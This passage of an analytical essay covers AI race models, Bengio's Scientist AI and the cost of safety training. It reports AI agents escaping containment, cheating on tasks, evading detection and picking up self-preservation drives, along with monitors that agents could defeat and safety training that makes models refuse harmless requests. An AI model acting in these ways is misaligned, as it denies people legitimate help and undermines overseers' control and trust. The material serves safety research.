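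Tan's model also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. If the winner in the example had to give half its prize to the loser, each developer would expect −160 whether it deployed first or second, so neither would have a reason to hurry. He therefore proposes sharing the prize, or making the developer that deploys pay for the harm, since a cost that falls only on the deployer does not cancel out. He also argues that smaller disasters would not slow the race, because they would not reduce the prize for winning. This seems too strong, since a small disaster could change how likely developers think a large one is, or convince them that their rivals have become more cautious.

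Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar result without assuming the race is always this desperate. Each firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI when the number of firms is below their critical number, but above it, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had left the market, so it may as well stay and hope to win. This could explain why some company leaders ask for regulation while spending billions on development, since rules that apply to every company reduce the pressure on each to race.

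### How much the prize adds

Companies might move too fast because each wants the prize for arriving first, or simply because each ignores the harm to the others. Gan (2026) tries to separate these two causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His model has three companies and covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest to serving customers. A company that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe destroys the value of all three.

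In Gan's model, racing companies use 50% of their computing power for capability research, get through the period in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would use 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% chance. The model predicts the outcome under the common rule given the figures for the race, which are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set how strongly the prize attracts the companies so that they would choose 50%.

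A racing company will accept another month of delay only if it removes far more danger than the common rule requires. Gan measures this danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of each month's risk. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it removes 0.25 percentage points of hazard, enough to make up for getting the profits later. A racing company requires about 8.3 points. Of this, 0.25 is again for the later profits, 0.5 is because the company ignores the other two companies' losses, and 7.5 is because it might lose the prize.

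If the prize for speed is removed but each company still ignores the others' losses, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is about 91% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. If the companies first start counting the harm their own research does to the others, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the prize accounts for only the remaining 39% of the improvement. The two shares differ because the two causes reinforce each other, and Gan averages the shares to 65%. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%.

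The results also depend on how much a head start matters. In the main version, a company a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize. Halving the prize's sensitivity to arrival time lowers the companies' research share to 8% and the chance of catastrophe to 49%. Nobody knows how much a year's lead in AI is worth, so these percentages are best read as illustrations.

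Requiring more safety work helps less when companies respond by speeding up their research. In Gan's model, when every company's safety share rises from 5% to 25%, racing companies raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. Gan concludes that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, under which AI companies promised safety controls and audits, would not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed.

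But these companies devote all their computing power to safety and research, leaving none for customers. They can do this because the model includes only what the companies are worth at the end of the period, not the revenue they earn before then. A real company that switched off its products would soon run out of money to buy chips, so the need to serve customers should limit how far companies can offset a safety requirement.

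One company slowing down alone brings a small benefit. Gan finds that if it adopts the research share that a common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, which gives 27% of the benefit of binding everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about such commitments. In their model, if a firm can convince its rivals that it will invest more in safety and move more cautiously, they slow down too, which can leave everyone better off.

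### When profit-seeking firms would slow down

The danger of a shared disaster can also hold firms back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. Each firm improves its AI at a speed between 0 and 1, which it can change at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits is possible only if the more advanced firm goes beyond what that knowledge can handle. Each firm's profits grow in proportion to α times its own speed and shrink in proportion to β times its rival's.

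Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 in one of their examples. With these values, if both firms slow from full speed to the speed of safety, each firm's profit growth falls by 1 because of its own slower progress and rises by 0.5 because of its rival's, a net loss of 0.5. If the risk from racing, measured as an average rate, is below 0.5, the firms race because slowing down is not worth it even if both do it. A firm that is ahead of a rival that never slows would lose the full 1 by slowing down. If the risk is above 1, even that firm would rather slow down for a while, so endless racing is no longer stable.

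At risks between 0.5 and 1, the firms may race or slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do. At a risk of 0.9, two level firms that keep pace with safety each earn about 16% more than they would by racing. But if one firm is slightly ahead and its rival keeps racing, the leader would earn about 1.5% less by slowing down until the rival caught up than by racing from the start. So each firm can have a good reason to race even though both would prefer not to.

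The shared disaster makes cooperation possible in this model but not in Tan's because the danger here depends on the most advanced system. When the leader slows down, the danger falls at once, and the rival has a chance to respond. If the disaster did not reduce the firms' own profits, they would have no reason to slow down at any level of risk. Slowing down would be easier to sustain than in the model if the firms also cared about harm to other people.

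To cooperate, firms must also be able to see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh consider a delay between a firm developing a system internally and releasing it, during which its rival cannot see it. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before the rival reacts, so a longer delay makes cooperation harder at intermediate levels of risk. They suggest that independent evaluators inside the companies could help by revealing progress earlier.

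This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that more information increases the danger. In their model, teams choose a safety level only once, so knowing a rival's strength only helps a team decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish a rival that speeds up by racing too. Public information may help even without repeated choices. Jensen and colleagues report that in a 2022 model by Emery-Xu and others, it lowers risk except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Real companies adjust their plans often and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is a better guide to the effects of transparency.

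The firms in this model do not pay for safety research, which advances at the same speed whatever they do. They can skip only the delay, which Leike calls the time-to-deployment tax. The companies in Gan's model also choose only their speed. So neither model shows whether competition would lead a company to cut its safety budget, although each gives a reason why it might release a dangerous system too soon.

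### Adding a buyer

The models of Armstrong and colleagues, Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh leave out buyers who refuse unsafe products. Suppose that in the two-team race, customers or a regulator can measure an AI's safety and will reject anything below 0.9. A team that goes lower earns nothing, so both teams stop at 0.9, even though they still want to beat each other. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to 10%, and each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.45.

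If nobody can measure safety before the AI is in use, the chance of disaster stays at 50%. In the original model, too, a developer earned nothing from an AI that caused a disaster, yet the teams still skimped on safety. The market argument works only if the buyer rejects the unsafe product before the disaster. If the buyer can detect only some dangers, as in the earlier example of a developer that trains its model to follow instructions but skips the tests, the teams will compete by neglecting the dangers the buyer can't detect.

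The models cannot establish whether real companies are in this position, because the most important numbers in them are assumptions. They do show that a sensible developer could skimp on safety while fearing the result, so a company leader's sincere concern about catastrophe is weak evidence that the company will pay for safety. Heavy safety spending by one company would not refute the race argument either, because even in the simplest of these models, teams choose complete safety when enmity is low or skill matters enough. Better evidence would be whether companies lose customers to faster rivals when they delay a product for safety, and whether they spend less on testing when a rival is close behind.

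## The case for a different design, and what Scientist AI would cost

In the race models, developers neglect safety because it takes time or computing power that they need to win. If a safe system cost no more than a dangerous one, they would gain little by building the dangerous one. Advocates of safe designs argue that a different kind of system could be safe and cost about as much as a general LLM. The most developed proposal of this kind is Scientist AI. Its inventor, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build it.

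In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio accepted much of the race argument. But he thinks that companies take excessive risks because they don't know how to be both safe and competitive, and that most would adopt a method that offered both. He agreed with the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that this would depend on the cost.

### How the predictor would learn

Bengio traces the danger to the way developers train general LLMs. He thinks a model picks up human drives such as self-preservation from the text it imitates in pre-training, and that reinforcement learning can then teach it to pursue results in ways nobody asked for. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and launched cyberattacks. Companies patch such faults as they find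 them, which he calls a game of cat and mouse. He says nobody can give a strong assurance that patching will work, though he does not claim it will fail.

Scientist AI starts with a predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and estimates the probability that it is true. LawZero would train it on much the same text as a general LLM, but software would first sort the text into two kinds of record. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this step contextualization. For almost everything people write, the software would record a communication act, meaning that a certain source said something at a certain time. It would record a statement as fact only if it was a direct measurement, the output of a computer program or a proven theorem. A flat-earth group's claim that the Earth is accelerating upward would enter the data as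 "the group said this in 2025", which is true even though the claim is false.

The predictor then has to explain the records. One possible explanation for any claim is that it is true, and training forces the predictor to assign a probability to the claim being true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bridge is closed 10% of the time. A local resident posts "the bridge is closed" 90% of the time when it is closed and 5% of the time when it is open. The post then appears with the bridge closed in 9% of all cases and with it open in 4.5%, so the probability that the bridge is closed, given the post, is 9 ÷ 13.5, or about 67%. If nine other people copied the post, the probability would stay at 67%. An independent report from an equally reliable person would raise it to about 97%.

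Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a general LLM would start repeating a falsehood it encountered often enough. Wiblin objected that current models mostly reject conspiracy theories. Bengio conceded this, but said the models still have biases that most people hold. Both agreed that general LLMs probably represent the truth internally, because it helps them predict text. Scientist AI would add a way to query that internal representation.

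Many questions people care about concern psychology, politics or society, where verified facts are rare. Bengio expects the predictor to learn from mathematics and computer programs what a factual statement looks like, and then to handle factual statements about people in the same way. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption that still needs testing. If the assumption is wrong, Bengio expects the predictor to give probabilities far from 0 and 1, which would accurately reflect its uncertainty but be of little use to a customer.

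### Why its answers should have no purpose

The training also follows a rule called consequence invariance. Developers may adjust the predictor only according to how well it explains a fixed set of past data. They may not reward it for anything that happens after it answers, even a forecast coming true, because a system rewarded for accurate forecasts could do better by persuading people to give it more computing power or by making the world easier to predict. Developers also may not choose between versions of the predictor by comparing the effects of their answers. They may use records of those effects only as ordinary data in a later training run. Bengio compares the predictor to a climate model, whose forecasts do not depend on what people will do with them.

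To turn the predictor into a product, LawZero would surround it with ordinary code that people can inspect. Before releasing an answer or letting an AI agent act, this code uses the predictor to estimate how likely the answer or action is to cause various harms. This check, the guardrail, blocks an answer if it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set limit compared with giving no answer. For example, if the chance of harm is 0.1% with no answer and 1% with one, answering multiplies the odds by about ten. Bengio thinks society should choose the limit.

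LawZero plans to offer the guardrail first as a check on other companies' agents. Later it hopes to build its own agent by asking the predictor which action would achieve the user's goal without causing harm. Bengio admits that he used to stress the non-agentic side of the idea too much, since companies are building agents and customers want them.

### What the safety case establishes

The safety case that LawZero published in July 2026 concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. A predictor could cause serious harm only by understating the danger in many answers in a coordinated way. Very few of the possible predictors would do this, and training has no direct reason to favour them because it never rewards consequences. The main theorem in Bengio and colleagues has this form:

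- chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the share of randomly initialised predictors with the same training error that are dangerous, measured at the error level where that share is largest. C is the most that training could multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion instead, the upper limit would be 100%, which is no protection. The theorem therefore gives real protection only if R is tiny and C is not too large, and it proves neither. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both and propose experiments to test their assumptions.

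The paper also sets several conditions. The data and the predictor's starting assumptions must not have been manipulated to produce a harmful result. The data must contain enough information for an ideal reasoner to recognise the dangers in question. Developers must train the predictor from scratch rather than start from an existing LLM. The paper also lists what contextualization must do but provides no finished procedure for it.

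Even under these conditions, the case covers only hidden goals in a single predictor. It leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, inputs designed to trick the system, and agents built on top of the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger safety system that also needs independent checks, which would add to the total cost.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That may be true, but the design could still be unaffordable. The accuracy results assume enough computing power and don't include an estimate of how much is needed. A general LLM might be far more useful for the same money even if every theorem in the paper is correct.

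### The price

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he did not expect training Scientist AI to cost significantly more or less than training a general LLM. Scientist AI can use the same neural networks and basic training algorithm, so it would also benefit from most improvements other developers make. The raw data is the same too. Engineers would decide whether to treat a whole database as verified, so nobody would need to check individual statements.

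Sharing an architecture with LLMs makes similar costs plausible but doesn't guarantee them, because Scientist AI has extra work to do. The predictor has to assign probabilities to possible explanations as well as to the records themselves, and another component, the Explainer, has to propose those explanations. If each record came with three explanatory statements, each as long as the record, the network would have to process about four times as much text. Answering hard questions could also take more compute, because the system averages over several explanations. General LLMs that reason before answering also use compute on extra text, so Scientist AI may not be at a disadvantage.

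Using Scientist AI to monitor a general LLM costs more because the developer needs both. Wiblin suggested that a monitor of equal ability would double the computing cost, and Bengio called this "roughly right". He added that a second general LLM as the monitor would also double the cost, and that developers could not be sure it was honest.

The guarantee applies only to a system trained from scratch, and Bengio said that a full-scale one would need billions of dollars. Developers could instead fine-tune an existing model with Scientist AI's data and objective, which is much cheaper but loses the guarantee. Bengio thinks the result would "probably" be fine, which is the kind of assurance he criticises other companies for relying on. He presents the fine-tuned model as an interim step, which he hopes will persuade someone to pay for the full version.

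He has been less consistent about how large the guardrail must be. At LawZero's launch he said that it should be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. In the 2026 interview he said that a guardrail needs less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm, but also that an agent could defeat a less smart monitor. These statements are compatible if a small specialist can recognise harm as well as a large agent can. That seems likely for a request to build a bomb, but much less likely for a subtle flaw in a long computer program, where the monitor may have to understand the program as well as the agent that wrote it.

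### A lifetime budget

Doubling the training cost does not necessarily double the total, because a developer also pays to run the model for its customers. Suppose training a general LLM costs 1 and serving it to customers over its lifetime costs 3, for a total of 4. A guardrail trained at the same scale adds 1, and running its checks adds only 1, rather than 3, since estimating a probability may take less work than writing an answer. The total rises by 50%, to 6. The table varies these invented numbers. In its last two rows, Scientist AI replaces the general LLM, so the same network answers questions and checks for harm.

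| System | Training | Serving | Guardrail training | Checks | Total | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General LLM alone | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | – |
| With an equal guardrail | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 50% |
| With an equal guardrail and costlier checks | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 100% |
| With a guardrail shared by four developers | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 5.25 | 31% |
| With a fine-tuned guardrail | 1 | 3 | 0.05 | 1 | 5.05 | 26% |
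| With a guardrail a tenth of the size | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.2 | 5% |
| Scientist AI, as efficient as the LLM | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 25% |
| Scientist AI, needing twice the computing power | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 150% |

For a popular product, the checks add more to the bill than the extra training run does. If serving customers cost 30 instead of 3, and the checks rose in proportion, to 10, the equal guardrail would add 11 to a bill of 31, and only 1 of that would be for training.

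Developers can also avoid most of this cost. A company can sell its agent without a separate guardrail, or switch the guardrail off when heavy demand makes computing power scarce. A Scientist AI system's honesty comes from its training, so a company that has built one cannot save money by removing that honesty. But the company could still remove the guardrail, as Bengio acknowledges. It could also choose not to build Scientist AI at all.

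False alarms would be another drawback. Bengio wants the guardrail to reject actions when it is unsure, which is sensible when the stakes are high. But an agent may take many steps to finish a task. If the guardrail wrongly blocked 5% of harmless steps at random, an agent would have only about an 8% chance of completing 50 steps without an interruption. At 0.1%, the chance would be 95%. Customers would notice the interruptions, though these need not ruin the task, because a blocked agent can try something else or ask a person.

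### Whether it could keep up

Many people doubt that a predictor can be as capable as an agent, because an agent can run experiments and learn from its mistakes, while observation alone often cannot show what causes what. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that making the best prediction from existing data is a separate problem from deciding what data to collect next. A good predictor can also estimate how much an experiment would reveal. Surrounding code could then use those estimates to propose useful experiments, and the guardrail could reject the harmful ones.

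Wiblin also worried about practical skill. He said that a year or two earlier, AI models knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page, and that learning to act took a lot of extra training. Bengio said that the predictor could learn from records of what other agents had done and what happened next. This would probably work for common tasks, but somebody has to build and run the agents that produce the records. If those agents are general LLMs, the efficiency gap should include part of their cost, as with distillation. The records may also contain few of the particular mistakes that a new agent would make.

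Bengio even expects Scientist AI to be more capable than a general LLM trained with the same data and computing power. It would reason in steps that the predictor can check, and its focus on causes should help when old patterns no longer hold. If he is right, the alignment tax would be negative. He thinks the system could sell even if it is not more capable, in fields such as banking where unreliable agents can do serious damage. That is a reasonable account of the first customers, but a product that sells only to banks would not remove the pressure on developers of general-purpose agents.

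Bengio gave two reasons why companies are not already using the design, even if it is both safer and more capable. The first was that he had not yet published the mathematics, so companies did not really understand the idea. The second was that fierce competition made them focus only on small improvements to their current methods. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports a further reason from an earlier interview, that immediate profits and lower costs draw leading laboratories towards autonomous agents.

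The first explanation no longer holds after the July paper. The point about attention is believable, but it weakens the safe-design argument. A leading company that moved 20% of its staff to Scientist AI would fall behind if the idea failed, even if the finished system would have been cheap. Wiblin suggested that a company already behind might take the risk, and Bengio found this plausible, but neither named one. So even a design with no alignment tax may need someone outside the leading companies to pay for the first convincing version.

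That version may also come too late. Bengio said that the full agent "might take more years than months", while companies are improving their own agents very quickly. He proposes releasing imperfect versions early, since a guardrail without the full guarantee could reduce the risk and allow more time for the rest of the work. The plan makes sense, but it gains time only if companies install the guardrail and, as a result, either slow down or avoid some accidents. They might instead treat it as a reason to release stronger agents sooner.

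Other safety researchers would rather work on improving current methods. Wiblin summarised their reasoning with an example in which fixing the most reckless practices cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%. A perfect design that removed the remaining ten percentage points would reduce the risk by only a quarter as much as those fixes. Bengio replied that people should pursue both, since his programme costs a fraction of what companies spend. That is a good answer for a government or a charity with money to spare, but less so for a safety team that has to choose one project.

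### Funding and evidence

LawZero's funding has grown quickly but remains well below the cost of a full-scale system. It had US$30 million at its launch and more than US$35 million by the time of its Gates Foundation grant, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. LawZero (2025) announced the grant in August 2025. In February 2026, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation. On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million.

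BetaKit reported that LawZero had secured the whole sum, although "up to" means the amount could be smaller. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. Bengio had said in April that hundreds of millions would be enough for a proof of concept, which he would then use to persuade companies to fund larger systems.

He described two experiments that could provide that proof. In one, LawZero would train a small model from scratch, probably with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and compare it with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would fine-tune a larger existing model and measure whether deception falls as training continues, without a loss of capability. LawZero has already found that most of the publicly available models it tried did worse on standard tests after a little fine-tuning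 on any data, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to those tests. To allow for this, LawZero could give another copy of the model the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning and compare the two.

The small-model experiment would be the better test of cost if LawZero counted the computing power used to sort the data, propose explanations and run the guardrail. The cost at commercial scale would still be uncertain.

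Neither experiment appears to have a published result as of December 2026. In late November, LawZero listed research on the theory of Scientist AI, the risks of agents and whether existing language models can detect disturbances in their own internal activity, but no direct comparison with a general LLM. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Bengio's claim that Scientist AI would cost about as much as a general LLM is still untested.

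## What it costs to make a general language model safe

Even if Scientist AI costs no more than Bengio expects, a developer will compare it with a general LLM plus the safeguards it needs. Most published measurements of alignment tax cover lost performance, one of Leike's three kinds, because anyone can download an open model, train it to refuse harmful requests, and test it before and after. Outsiders can't measure a company's spending on staff and testing in the same way.

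### Lost ability

Leike reports in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that OpenAI mixed some of the original pre-training text into InstructGPT's later training, which recovered most, but not all, of the performance it had lost in question answering and translation. A model trained only on a new kind of answer tends to lose earlier abilities, and the old text helps prevent this. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a broader study by Lin and others, who found similar losses from training on human feedback. Merging the parameters of different versions of a model reduced these losses most, but a slight loss remained.

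Researchers found much larger losses when they tried to make reasoning models safe. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters that gave harmful answers to 60.4% of a set of harmful questions. They trained it on 1,000 examples of safe responses to such questions, using two kinds of example. One kind showed the same short reasoning each time, followed by a flat refusal. The other, from a dataset called SafeChain, showed long reasoning before the answer.

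Training s1.1-32B on short refusals cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but lowered its average score on three tests of mathematics and science from 63.4 to 32.5. Training it on SafeChain lowered the average only to 56.3, but left harmful answers at 30.8%. The model that s1.1-32B was built from had scored 40.8 before it was trained to reason at length, so training on short refusals erased more than the entire gain from reasoning training and left a model too weak to sell as a reasoning model.

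Leike's conversion of lost performance into inference compute gives a rough estimate of the tax. On one of the tests, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, the short refusals reduced the score from 12 correct answers (40%) to four (13%). A model with a 13% chance of solving a problem has a 44% chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts. Getting back to 40% would therefore take at least four times as much computing power, a tax of 300% or more.

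Safety training can also reduce a model's ability without making it safer. When Huang and colleagues used SafeChain on LIMO, another 32-billion-parameter model, its science score fell by eight points and its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. With SafeChain, a DeepSeek model of the same size lost just one point in science, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

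Huang and colleagues call their procedure a simplified version of what companies do. They added safety training last and on its own, whereas DeepSeek reported training its R1 model for helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together in the final stage. The results are a reason to avoid adding safety carelessly at the end, but they are weak evidence of how much a large company's model loses from safety training.

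### Why some methods cost less

Huang and colleagues suspected that training on SafeChain did little damage to the smaller model because SafeChain's examples, which came from a larger DeepSeek model, resembled the smaller model's own writing. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this idea on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the first model. Before the safety training, they had the model restate each example in its own words. They used the original example if the restatement was too long or included comments on the instructions.

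Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8 on four reasoning tests. Ordinary training on each of three safety datasets reduced this to 18.5, 40.7 and 21.1, while training on the restated examples reduced it to 48.7, 44.1 and 42.3. Either way, the model gave safe responses at least 96% of the time, up from 38% before training. Unfamiliar wording therefore seems to explain much of the loss on the first and third datasets. On the second, restating the examples recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 lost points. Even the best result was nine points below the original model. *ThinkSafe* (2026) also has the model write its own safety examples and reports a favourable balance between safety and reasoning.

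*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) claims to eliminate the loss of reasoning ability from safety training. Its method trains for safety and reasoning at the same time. Each training step changes the model's parameters, and if the step for safety partly opposes the step for reasoning, the method removes the opposing part. Suppose a model had only two parameters, and better reasoning required a higher value for the second. If the safety step was +3 on the first and −1 on the second, the method would keep the +3 and drop the −1. The guarantee that safety steps won't harm reasoning is exact only for very small steps, because the best direction for reasoning changes as the parameters change, but the method also limits the damage from larger steps.

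Average scores changed little. For models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the average across five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points, respectively. On a test of general knowledge, the score of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.6 to 85.3. Losses on some individual tests were larger, including a drop from 39.8 to 33.7 on one of the 7-billion-parameter model's coding tests.

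Much of the benefit may come from mixing in ordinary material, which was OpenAI's old remedy. When Sun, Liu and colleagues left the reasoning examples out of the 7-billion-parameter model's training, it lost 2.5 points in mathematics and 3.6 in coding. When they kept those examples but stopped removing the conflicts, it lost 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding.

Another way to limit the loss is to intervene only when the model is about to produce something harmful. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3.5-9B, a model that answers questions about images. Before each token, or piece of a word, a small detector uses the model's internal state to estimate the risk. If the risk is high, the detector switches on an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained to steer the answer toward safe content. It keeps the adapter on for at least eight tokens, then switches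 it off if the risk has fallen.

SafeRI raised the model's average safety score from 86.6 to 88.9 and lowered its average ability score from 67.9 to 67.6, a drop smaller than the typical variation between training runs. Leaving the same adapter on constantly gave a safety score of 89.4 but an ability score of 60.4. DPO, a common way of training on people's preferences, gave scores of 88.9 and 45.0. People who propose a new method have little reason to spend weeks tuning its rivals, so a competent company would probably lose less ability with DPO than Ma and colleagues did. Still, the three methods achieved nearly the same safety, so the choice of method clearly has a large effect on how much ability the model loses.

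### Comparing results from different studies

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) report a negative alignment tax in *UpSafe°C*. After they added safety components to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, its average score on three general tests rose from 70.7 to 75.3, and its mathematics score rose from 77.4 to 84.4.

Sun, Liu and colleagues used the same DeepSeek model and mathematics test but measured a score of 92.8 before any safety training. The 84.4 that the other team reported as an improvement is well below that. The two teams must have run the test differently, perhaps by allowing different amounts of reasoning or marking answers differently. The 15-point gap between their baselines is larger than most of the taxes researchers are trying to measure. Comparing scores before and after training within one study can still be informative, but ranking methods by scores from different studies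 is risky.

### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training has the annoying effect of making a model refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. A mathematics test cannot detect this effect.

Sun, Liu and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter model on harmless requests of this kind. It refused 4.7% of them before safety training and 47.7% afterwards. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced the figure to 22.3% but made the model somewhat less safe. Their main safety results and the ability scores that show almost no loss both match the version that refused 47.7%, so the model kept its ability to solve problems but became much less willing to answer some harmless requests.

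How much this matters depends on what customers ask. If one request in 20 resembled those in the test, the model would wrongly refuse about an additional 2% of all requests, or 0.9% with the extra harmless examples. The share would probably be much lower for a poetry app, but a company selling to hospitals or security researchers might lose customers over these refusals.

The results for UpSafe°C depend heavily on the test questions. On one test of harmless requests, it made Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, slightly more willing to answer. On a harder test, the share of requests the model answered in full fell from 71.6% to 60.2%. Complete refusals rose from 26.2% to 30.1%, and the rest of the drop was a shift to partial answers, some of which may still have been useful.

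UpSafe°C also has a dial, called the safety temperature, that the operator can adjust without new training. Higher settings make the model safer but more likely to refuse harmless requests, and the lowest setting represents the original model. This is convenient for an operator whose needs vary, but a company facing complaints about refusals could also easily turn the dial down.

### Computing power

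UpSafe°C puts its safety components inside the general LLM, which passes text through a stack of layers. In three of these layers, the method adds three copies of one component. The copies learn from 1,000 harmful requests. A router then learns to send harmful text mostly to the copies and harmless text mostly to the original, using two of the four components each time.

Llama-3.1-8B grows by 19.8% with these additions, from 8.03 to 9.62 billion parameters, all of which need space in memory. But because the router uses only some of them at a time, the number of calculations rises by just 7.3%, from 1.93 to 2.07 trillion operations in the test that Sun, Yu and colleagues ran. (Counting each multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation gives 0.965 and 1.03 trillion.)

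A separate filter is simpler, but it can need more computing power. Sun, Yu and colleagues compared their method with an 8-billion-parameter filter that checked every request before it reached Llama-3.1-8B. A model's computation grows roughly in proportion to its parameters and the amount of text it processes. If requests and answers are equally long, this filter adds about 50% to the computation, because it processes the request but generates almost no text. Checking answers too would raise the overhead to about 100%. For a model 50 times as large, the same filter would add only about 1% for requests, or 2% for both. Percentage overheads therefore tend to be smaller for large models, provided that a small filter is good enough to protect them.

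A safeguard can add few calculations and still slow a model considerably. SafeRI's detector and adapter add only about 6 million parameters to a 9-billion-parameter model, less than 0.1%. In a speed test, the model produced 20.5 tokens a second with SafeRI and 32.7 without it, a drop of 37%. The average time to finish an answer rose by 18.7%, from 7.5 to 8.9 seconds.

Neither percentage reliably estimates what customers would notice. Ma and colleagues tested 20 harmful requests, one at a time, on a single Nvidia H200 chip. The unprotected model wrote long harmful answers, so the time it needed to read the image and the request was spread over more tokens, which lowered its average time per token. SafeRI wrote less and still took longer, so its extra work clearly caused some delay. On harmless requests, the adapter would stay off most of the time, so the delay might be smaller.

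Filtering the pre-training data is a one-time cost. As a rule of thumb, training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as reading it with a model of the same size. A filter with a hundredth of the new model's parameters could therefore read all the training text using about 0.3% of the computation used in pre-training. A filter a tenth of the model's size would add about 3%. If the developer discards half of the text, the filter reads twice as much as the model trains on, so these figures double.

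Mistakes in filtering the training data may cost more than the filtering itself. If a developer removes too much chemistry text and customers complain, repairing the model could require repeating part of a pre-training run that took months. A mistake in the final safety training is much cheaper to correct.

*JT-Safe-V2* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate use of pre-training data. The team, part of the Chinese telecoms company China Mobile, labelled documents with details such as source, date, reasoning steps and intended audience. They call the result a safety-by-design model, but it still learns by predicting text and then by reinforcement learning. It is therefore a general LLM with safeguards at every stage of training rather than a different kind of system.

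The developers claim leading results in both safety and general ability, and lower running costs than using their largest model for everything. They put the saving at "more than 30%" in one place and 42% in another. It comes from a router that sends easy requests to cheaper models, including some made by other companies. A developer that had done no safety work could save money the same way, so the saving is not evidence of a negative alignment tax.

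### Staff, testing and time

The final safety training can take very little computing power. Huang and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model on the short refusals in ten minutes, using eight H200 chips. Training on SafeChain's longer examples took about 15 minutes. Each run was equivalent to about two hours or less on a single chip, which would cost a few dollars to rent. Larger projects need more computing power. Sun, Liu and colleagues used 1,024 chips and 15,000 examples to safety-train the full DeepSeek-R1, and also paid for a second AI model to grade the answers.

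People are likely to cost more than chips. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, including researchers' time, writing the code for training on human feedback, and hiring and managing people to rate answers. He did not list the tests developers now run on their leading models to check whether the models could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

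It is hard to say what Leike's guess implies for a newer system. Suppose a system costs $300 million to develop, ten times as much as its predecessor. If alignment still took 5–20% of the budget, it would cost $15–60 million. If the developer could reuse its previous alignment work and spend no more than before, alignment would cost $1.5–6 million. Leike's reasoning supports the lower range if the work stays the same, but he also expected companies to put larger teams on more expensive models.

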